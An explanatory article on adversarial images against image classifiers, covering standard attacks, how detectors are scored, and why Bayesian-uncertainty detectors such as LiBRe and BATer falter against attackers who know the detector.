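# Detecting adversarial images: Bayesian uncertainty, activation paths, class-conditional reconstruction, and attackers who know the detector

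## What adversarial images are and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a class, such as "truck", "cat" or the digit 7. In 2013, two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, showed that an attacker can deliberately cause such a network to make errors. They changed the pixels of correctly classified pictures by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the network then assigned the pictures to a different class. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial image, while a benign image is one that nobody has altered to cause an error.

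Much of the early work on defences tried to build classifiers that give the right class despite the adversarial change. Most of these attempts failed. According to Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, researchers therefore turned to detection, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag the picture, without finding the right class, and the system can then refuse to answer or pass the case to a person.

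### The definition and the budget

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. Each runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Write $C(x)$ for the class that the network assigns and $y$ for the correct one. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length, and the result $x' = x + \delta$ is adversarial if

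$$C(x) = y, \qquad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack, which is harder, aims for one particular class $t$.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The two norms can rank changes differently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of about 0.03 and an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both norms, which is the maximum possible for $L_\infty$. An $L_\infty$ budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel slightly,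 while an $L_2$ budget also allows a few large changes. Some attacks use a third measure, $L_0$, which counts the altered pixels.

None of these norms matches human vision exactly, and too large a budget can make an evaluation meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier evaluation let the attacker change every value by more than half its range, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

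The experiments repeatedly use three collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Results on MNIST alone deserve some suspicion, because Carlini and Wagner found that defences that made attacks somewhat harder on MNIST did much less on CIFAR-10.

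### Three standard attacks

Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with $n$, while the $L_\infty$ budget stays at $\epsilon$ however large the picture is. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

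Deep networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies it. The attacker needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how wrong the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ is when the true class is $y$. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters. The attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the error worse. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

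$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version takes one gradient computation. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the class that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, predicted. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, they made a network misclassify 87% of images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong answers. A detector that flags only low-confidence outputs will therefore miss many adversarial images.

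One large step can overshoot, since the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection: whenever a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the budget. FGSM is the special case of a single full-size step from the original image.

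Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 7 or 20 steps of 2/255. More steps made the attack stronger. A network that they had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of benign images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were nearly equal. From these experiments they conjectured, without proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper on open models that process images, still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

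FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the worst error inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went the other way and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. Their attack works on the logits $Z(x)_i$, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. In its $L_2$ form the attacker minimises

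$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The difference inside the second term is the strongest rival class's score minus the target class's score, so it becomes negative once the target leads. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker seeks, because increasing the lead beyond $\kappa$ does not reduce the second term any further.

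The search itself goes as follows.

1. Write the image as $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$. This always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can adjust $w$ freely and never leave the valid range.
2. Pick a value for $c$ and lower the objective by gradient descent on $w$.
3. If the class has not changed, $c$ was too small, so raise it. If it has changed, lower $c$ and try for a smaller perturbation.
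4. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the closest image that reached the target class.

The Carlini and Wagner attack became known for succeeding every time against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. This success explains why detector papers since then usually report this attack, and why a good result against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

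For detectors, $\kappa$ matters as much as the size of the change. At $\kappa = 0$, the image barely crosses into the target class, so a test for unstable outputs may catch it. At a high value, such as the 50 that Mądry and colleagues tried, the image lies well inside that class but requires a larger perturbation. Not every evaluation covers both cases. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) noted that one earlier detector with good results on low-confidence images had never been tested on high-confidence ones.

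### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need the classifier's gradients, so the attacker must have its parameters. Whether the attacker also knows about the detector affects what a detector's score means more than the choice of attack does.

In an oblivious attack, the attacker targets only the classifier, unaware that a detector exists. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker "zero-knowledge" and regard the test as the minimum any detector should pass; Wang and colleagues call the same setting "grey-box". In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, usually with full knowledge of both. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's parameters, but can query the model and observe its outputs, or train a substitute model and use images that fool it. The substitute method often works because an image that fools one network tends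 to fool others.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks of this kind into white-box and black-box. In a detector paper, "white-box" may mean only that the attacker knew the classifier, though the term suggests an attacker who knows everything. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, list FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner results as white-box, although those attacks did not try to evade the detector. They then built a separate attack that did. The earlier figures are therefore for oblivious attacks, and a reader who takes them for the worst case will overestimate the method.

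### Detection as a test for anomalies

Nearly every detector computes an anomaly score $s(x)$ for an image $x$ and flags the image if $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Detectors differ in the score they use. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) classifies adversarial images as intentional anomalies, as distinct from unintentional ones such as a photograph of something that belongs to none of the classes. According to the paper, detection is hard because the boundary of the normal region is difficult to draw in a network's feature space and because adversarial images tend to resemble normal data.

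The threshold can be set using benign images alone. Qin and colleagues scored a set of benign validation images and put $\tau$ at the 95th percentile, so the detector flags 5% of them. This share of benign images flagged is the false positive rate. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) targets a rate of 2% in the same way, for models that handle both images and text.

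*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the classifier and detector as one function that outputs "reject" when an image is flagged and a class otherwise. The system is robust on an image if it classifies the benign version correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within the perturbation budget. Rejecting the benign version counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected every image would count as robust.

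Detectors also differ in their training data. Some designers train a second classifier to tell benign images from adversarial ones made with known attacks. Others model only benign images and flag any image that fits the model poorly. The first approach can work very well on the attacks used in training, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may not generalize to other attacks. It can also fail even on those it was trained on. Carlini and Wagner trained two such detectors on images from their own attack. Both caught about 98% of new adversarial images on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, for which the original designers had made no claim, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%.

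Learning from benign images avoids dependence on particular attacks, but the dependence returns if the designer tries several layers or thresholds and keeps whichever does best on the test attacks. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, count this kind of tuning among the common ways in which security papers reach inflated results.

### How to read the scores

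The plainest measure is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate: with the threshold at, say, 5% false alarms, what share of adversarial images does the detector flag? The answer depends on the threshold, so many papers prefer a figure that does not. Sliding the threshold from strict to lax and plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the AUROC, which has a simple meaning:

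$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{adversarial}}) > s(x_{\text{benign}})\big)$$

for one adversarial and one benign image drawn at random, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and coin-tossing scores 0.5. It remains the main measure in work as recent as *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another. The figures also show how much the training attack matters. In *NCCR* (2025), detectors that had learned from FGSM or PGD images reached about 0.99 on FGSM images, while one that had learned from an $L_0$ attack reached 0.92.

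A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every adversarial image scores above 95% of benign images and below the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet at a false positive rate of 1% the detector catches no adversarial images. Arp and colleagues recommend computing the area only over tolerable false positive rates.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that adversarial images tend to look more normal than benign ones by the detector's own measure. At 0.2, an adversarial image gets a higher anomaly score than a benign one only one time in five. This can easily happen when the detector treats low confidence as the sign of an attack, because a Carlini-Wagner image with a large $\kappa$ may produce a more confident output than most real photographs do. Detectors of AI-generated pictures, which face a related problem, can fail in the same way. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated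 Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), the AUROC of three such detectors fell to 0.5 or below once the attacker could change each pixel value by 3/255 or 4/255. Random noise does not explain such drops. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of detector, noise with the same maximum size as the attack lowered the AUROC by 10 to 16%, while the attack lowered it by 65 to 87%.

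*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) observed that the owner of a worse-than-chance detector should reverse its decisions. That would work against one fixed attack, but the reversed detector would let through the attacks that the original caught, and an attacker who learned of the reversal could make images that the original would have flagged.

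Neither AUROC nor the detection rate takes account of whether the attack worked. Some altered images fail to fool the classifier, and missing those does no harm. Qin and colleagues therefore proposed the undetected rate, the share of all $N$ attempts that fool the classifier and also pass the detector:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{ and } \ s(x'_i) \le \tau\,\big].$$

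If 400 of 1,000 attempts fool the classifier and 100 of those 400 pass the detector, the undetected rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. Dividing by the 400 successes instead would give 25%. Similar quantities are called "bypass rate" and "system defeat rate", and the denominator needs checking each time.

All these measures leave out how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is adversarial and that the detector catches 95% of these with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million images, 100 are adversarial and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 benign ones, which is 49,995. The share of alarms that are real is

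$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. Catching every adversarial image would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Axelsson made this argument about intrusions into computer networks and concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what a detector can do.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will vary by system. But the proportion of adversarial images in test sets is often far from any plausible rate. The 2026 sparse autoencoder detector was tested on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. If a detector caught 95% of adversarial images with a 2% false positive rate, 98% of its alarms would be correct on such a set, but only about 0.5% would be correct at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

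The views below differ on what the score $s(x)$ should be based on: the uncertainty of a Bayesian model, the neurons that an image activates, a failed attempt to rebuild the image from its predicted class, or unusual features and outputs that change under small disturbances. An opposing view is that no score will help much, because detecting adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

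## The case for Bayesian uncertainty as the signal

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs on a limited set of photographs are right, but it does little to constrain the outputs on pictures unlike them. Supporters of Bayesian detection hold that an adversarial image lies outside the region that the training images cover, however ordinary it looks to a person. Many different parameter settings fit the training images about equally well. These settings should give similar outputs on benign images, because the training data constrain them there, but different outputs on adversarial images. The detector measures how much the outputs differ and uses that as its anomaly score.

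Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, therefore treat adversarial images as a special case of out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the training data, though they acknowledge that people may not notice the shift. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, start from the same assumption. The argument is appealing largely because it does not depend on a particular attack, so a detector built on it should not need adversarial images for training.

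Bayesian uncertainty can detect adversarial images only if those images lie off the training distribution and the plausible models disagree about them. The second condition is more doubtful. Plausible models could disagree about most images off the distribution and still agree on a few, and an attacker could choose to send one of those few.

### Posteriors, approximations and ensembles

Write $w$ for a network's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Ordinary training keeps one good value of $w$. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all values, the posterior, which follows from Bayes' rule:

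$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The prior $p(w)$ describes which values of $w$ were plausible before training, and $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ measures how well a network with parameters $w$ predicts the training labels. To classify an image, the Bayesian neural network averages the class probabilities $p(y \mid x, w)$ over the posterior.

The spread around that average is what interests a detector. Let $H$ be the entropy of a set of class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged output then splits into two parts:

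$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and two equally plausible networks. If both networks assign 50% to each class, their average is 50-50 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from ambiguity in the picture. If one assigns 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the average is still 50-50, but all the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the networks. Under the off-distribution argument, adversarial images should produce this second pattern. If both networks assign 100% to the same wrong class, both kinds of uncertainty are zero and the score does not flag the image.

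Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, comes closest, but it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and tunes $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big),$$

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. The usual "mean-field" version gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Such a distribution tends to cluster around one solution and so to understate how many others would fit. A deep ensemble avoids this by brute force. The designer trains several networks separately and treats each as equally probable, at several times the cost.

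Dropout is the approximation that needs the least computation. It is a training method that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, and designers normally disable it afterwards. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, so that every pass through the network uses a slightly different model and the passes stand in for samples from the posterior. In 2017, Reuben Feinman and colleagues built what *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first detector of adversarial images to use such uncertainty estimates. It sends the same image through the network many times and flags it if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner broke it within the year, but later designers kept the idea and looked for better approximations and measures of variation.

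### Lightweight Bayesian Refinement

Deng and colleagues designed Lightweight Bayesian Refinement (LiBRe) to be added to an existing network without harming its accuracy. It makes only the end of the network Bayesian.

1. Take a trained classifier, here the standard network ResNet-50, and make 20 copies of its last block of layers. The copies start out identical, and all of them share the earlier layers.
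2. Fine-tune for six passes through the training data. For each image in a batch, pick one of the 20 copies at random and train that copy, together with the shared layers, to classify the image correctly.
3. At the same time, add uniform random noise to each image, run the result through two different copies, and reward differences between their features.
4. To classify a new image, run the shared layers once and then all 20 copies. Their averaged output gives the class, and the variance of their features gives the anomaly score.

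The features $z^{(t)}$ are the list of numbers that copy $t$ of the block produces, before the network turns them into class probabilities. With $T$ copies, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|z^{(t)}\big\|_2^2 - T\,\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z^{(t)}\Big\|_2^2\right],$$

which equals the variance of each feature across the copies, added up over all features.

With three copies and two features, the copies might produce (1.0, 2.0), (1.1, 2.0) and (0.9, 2.0) for a benign image. The squared lengths add up to 15.02, and three times the squared length of the mean (1.0, 2.0) is 15, so $U = (15.02 - 15)/2 = 0.01$. For an adversarial image, they might produce (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The squared lengths add up to 28, and three times the squared length of the mean (2, 2) is 24, so $U = (28 - 24)/2 = 2$. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two images. In the ImageNet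 experiments, benign images usually scored below 0.5.

The reward in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \min\big(\|\tilde z_i^{(a)} - \tilde z_i^{(b)}\|_2^2,\; \gamma\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch, $\tilde z_i^{(a)}$ and $\tilde z_i^{(b)}$ are the features of the noised image $i$ under two randomly chosen copies, and $\gamma = 0.5$ caps the reward. For two copies, $U$ is exactly half the squared distance between their features, so the term directly trains the network to give noised images a high score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the result away from the true Bayesian posterior.

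The ImageNet test used ten attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 or an $L_2$ budget on the same scale. The iterative attacks took 20 steps of 1/255. The test also ran the Carlini-Wagner loss through this procedure, with $\kappa = 0$, instead of searching for the smallest change that works. The attacks were oblivious, meaning they targeted the averaged output of all 20 copies but did not take the score into account.

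After refinement, accuracy on benign images was 76.19%, compared with 76.13% before. The AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every attack, and stayed in that range when the adversarial images were generated using a different network, ResNet-152, where dropout reached only 0.61 to 0.72. For an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, the AUROC was 0.97. The method also worked for face recognition, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, and for an object detector, with 0.94 to 0.97.

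These scores are very good, and the comparisons show what produces them. The table gives the ImageNet AUROC for four of the attacks. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image before each step.

| Model and score | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe, feature variance | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |
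| LiBRe, one copy per batch | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
| Dropout, feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Dropout, softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |
| Mean-field network, feature variance | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| Mean-field network with the noise term | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

Softmax variance, the variance of the class probabilities across copies, does far worse than chance at detecting the Carlini-Wagner attack. If every copy gives 99.9% to the same wrong class, the probabilities hardly vary, even though the underlying features may vary. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the information a network discards when it converts features into probabilities.

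The mean-field rows are harder to reconcile with the original argument. A network that was Bayesian throughout, with no special training, gave FGSM images *lower* uncertainty than benign ones nine times out of ten. Adding the noise term raised its AUROC from 0.102 to 0.986. That term does not follow from Bayes' rule, yet it accounted for most of the detection performance on single-step attacks. The ablations do not test LiBRe without the term, so they don't show how much the 20 copies contribute by themselves.

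### Whether random noise stands in for an attack

Deng and colleagues defend the noise term by saying that uniformly noised images "encompass all kinds of adversarial examples". This is nearly right for $L_\infty$ attacks, because an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can only reach points in a box around the original image, and uniform noise of size $\epsilon$ or more can land anywhere in that box. It does not hold for the three $L_2$ attacks in their experiments, which can change a few pixels by more than the noise ever does.

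The bigger difficulty is how rarely a random sample lands near an adversarial point. In the linear model from the previous section, an attacker shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. If all the weights have the same size $m$, uniform noise with the same maximum shifts it by an amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon m \sqrt{n/3}$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\epsilon m n}{\epsilon m \sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n}.$$

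An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so the attack lies 672 standard deviations from the average noised image. Even an attack with one hundredth of that effect lies 6.7 standard deviations out. Random noise gets that far in the harmful direction about once in 100 billion tries, whereas six passes through ImageNet supply fewer than 8 million noised images. Real networks are not linear, so the exact figures mean little, but the size of the gap still matters.

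In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues averaged a dropout network's accuracy over many thresholds for refusing to answer. The average was 99.37% on benign images alone. It fell to 22.85% when they replaced half the images with PGD images, but was 99.35% when they instead used images with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equaled the attack's budget.

The noise term still works against oblivious attacks, most likely because it makes the copies sensitive to fine-grained disturbance in general, which standard attacks happen to produce. But a harmless photograph with a lot of sensor noise should also score high, causing false alarms, and an attacker who knows about the score can look for a disturbance that does not raise it.

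### An attacker who also minimises the uncertainty

Deng and colleagues ran that test themselves and reported it in an appendix. They added a term to each attack so that it lowers the feature variance while changing the predicted class. The AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.036 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 0.994 to 0.22 against PGD. Seven of the ten attacks ended between 0.04 and 0.25, which means the detector usually scored their images as less suspicious than ordinary photographs.

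The scores for the other three attacks hardly changed, at 0.9996 for FGSM, 0.96 for its $L_2$ version and 0.9998 for DIM. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, where the uncertainty is already low, and that gradient is probably a poor guide to the uncertainty where the step ends. Deng and colleagues do not explain the result for DIM, which takes as many steps as the attacks that succeeded. The appendix also does not report how often the modified attacks still fooled the classifier, so we don't know how often they did so undetected.

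They reply that LiBRe is likely to fail if attackers have full knowledge of it but remains powerful otherwise. They expected that training on such attacks would help and left this to future work. This is a considerable retreat from the original argument, which was that adversarial images in general lie where plausible models disagree. Unless most of the modified attacks failed to change the class, there are images within the same perturbation limit that the network gets wrong and on which all 20 copies agree. LiBRe's scores then apply only to the images that standard attacks happen to find.

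### A detector that compares distributions

Li and colleagues proposed another Bayesian detector, BATer, in the same year. Every weight in its network is random, with its own mean and spread, which doubles the number of parameters. BATer checks whether the activity an image produces inside the network resembles that of training images from the predicted class, instead of using disagreement itself as the score.

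The detector runs the image through the network several times and collects the values of all neurons in layer $j$. It treats these as draws from a single distribution $h_j(x)$. Training images of the predicted class $c$ give a reference distribution $h_j^c$, and the detector computes

$$d_j(x) = W_1\big(h_j(x),\, h_j^c\big).$$

Here $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. A picture of a cat that the network classifies as a car should activate its layers differently than pictures of real cars do. A logistic regression combines the distances from several layers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The regression is trained on adversarial images, and Li and colleagues also chose the layers by how well each separated benign from adversarial images, so BATer lacks the independence from particular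 attacks that made the Bayesian idea attractive.

Using random weights improved detection. For PGD images, AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 across the CIFAR-10 classes with an ordinary network, and from 0.92 to 0.995 with the Bayesian one. Overall, BATer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Carlini-Wagner images, 0.995 on FGSM and 0.97 on PGD. But AUROC makes some of the results look better than they are. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images was 0.94, yet the detector caught only 15% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

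Raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 10 or 20 defeats some detectors, but BATer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.99. The selected layers changed, however, so the detector had in effect been retuned for the new attack, using examples that a real attacker would not supply in advance.

Li and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows the detector. They did not attack the score directly because they judged that the simulated distributions and the Wasserstein distance made it hard to differentiate. They had noticed that PGD images produce more widely spread values in the later layers, so they added a penalty that keeps the final class scores close together. They also restricted BATer to the last few layers, since the attack might not affect the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.89, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from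 81% to 0.2%.

A stronger attack could use the gradient of the Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, the distance between two equal-sized samples is the average gap between their sorted values, which has a usable gradient almost everywhere. The attacker can handle the random weights by averaging gradients over several passes, as Li and colleagues did in their own PGD attack. The 0.89 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it.

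*Adversarial Image Detection Based on Bayesian Neural Layers* (Ávila Moreno, Hortúa and Mora-Valencia, 2025) repeated the approach with a more flexible approximation to the posterior, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. In its experiments, Bayesian networks separated benign and adversarial images better than ordinary ones. The benefit of the more flexible posterior is less clear. In one fully Bayesian network on MNIST, the Wasserstein gap under the stronger PGD attack was 1.69 with the flexible posterior and 3.86 with the plain one. These distances are hard to compare between networks with different internal scales, and they do not translate into a detection rate.

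### Attacking Bayes

By the early 2020s a number of papers assumed that Bayesian networks resist attack. For detection, the main evidence was a 2018 study by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, who used dropout on pictures of cats and dogs and found that epistemic uncertainty helped to expose adversarial images. Feng and colleagues checked the study's code and found three errors. A normalisation step leaked information between test images, the code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, and the attack twice applied the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. A second softmax weakens the attack because it flattens the output and distorts the gradient that the attacker relies on. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

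Feng and colleagues then tested Bayesian neural networks built with four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, mean-field variational inference and a newer variational method that works on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Half the test images were benign and half adversarial. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged each network's accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If attacks always succeed, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects benign images first scores 12.5%.

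On CIFAR-10, ordinary 40-step PGD, which does not target uncertainty, lowered the three tested methods' scores to 20–23%. PGD+, a two-stage attack that uses 40 steps to change the class and another 40 to lower the uncertainty within the same budget, lowered all three to about 20%. FGSM was much less effective, leaving scores of 77–85%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, with scores close to the minimum, but their figures show one exception. On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 63% under PGD and 60% under PGD+, better than random refusal, while the other methods scored between 18% and 27% under PGD+. A defender of the Bayesian view could argue that the failures come from poor approximations. But the exception is small, because the same method fell to 48% and 41% on the harder clothing pictures, and nobody can run it on a network large enough for ImageNet.

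These results seem to conflict with those of LiBRe, whose plain Bayesian baselines detected PGD images well and FGSM images badly. The choice of score explains most of the difference. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty in the class probabilities. When Deng and colleagues did the same with their dropout network, they got the same pattern, with 0.76 for FGSM and 0.05 for PGD. An iterative attack makes the network confidently wrong, so uncertainty in the class probabilities vanishes, though the features may still vary.

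Feng and colleagues did not test LiBRe or BATer, which they regard as departures from standard Bayesian inference. They refute the claim that a Bayesian network detects adversarial images simply by being Bayesian. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua accept that conclusion and use Bayesian methods to model the attacker's behaviour during training or at test time.

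An attacker can also target the uncertainty itself. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small perturbations within an $L_2$ budget substantially shifted the uncertainty of a Bayesian network on MNIST, and one of the attacks aimed for high entropy. An attacker who can raise uncertainty at will can make a detector flag harmless images until its owner switches it off. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than of how serious the danger is.

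### Which uncertainty to measure

If the off-distribution argument were right, epistemic uncertainty should be the best signal, since it isolates disagreement between models. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared a range of total, aleatoric and epistemic measures using ensembles of ten networks. They tested ordinary unfamiliar images, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, and the best measure was not an epistemic one in 15 of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data. Epistemic measures did better on moderately corrupted versions of familiar images, which are arguably closer to adversarial ones.

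At a perturbation budget of 8/255, measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty worked best for detecting FGSM images, and measures of epistemic uncertainty worked best for PGD images. PGD also made the attacked network more confident than it was on the original images, so a detector that flags high entropy in that network's own predictions would tend to flag the originals instead.

The set-up favoured the ensemble because Schweighofer and colleagues attacked only one of its ten networks, so the other nine could still give different predictions. They did not attack the average of the ten, but they expected similar results because adversarial images tend to transfer between similar networks. They also say that they used the attacks to study the measures and do not claim robustness. The best measure depends on the attack, which a designer cannot know beforehand.

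### Evidential networks

All the methods so far need several passes or several copies. Evidential networks produce an uncertainty estimate in one pass. For each of $K$ classes the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $\alpha_i = e_i + 1$ and $S = \sum_i \alpha_i$,

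$$\mathbb{E}[p_i] = \frac{\alpha_i}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Here $u$ measures epistemic uncertainty. With ten classes and no evidence, $S = 10$ and $u = 1$. With 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the other classes, $S = 100$, the probability of "cat" is 91% and $u = 0.1$.

The weakness of the formula is that the prediction and the uncertainty depend on the same outputs. An attacker who produces 90 units of evidence for "truck" therefore gets a wrong answer with low uncertainty, and there is no second model to check it against. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that the basic version has no mechanism for recognising inputs far from the training data and can be overconfident there, whereas the off-distribution argument only holds if it is uncertain on those inputs.

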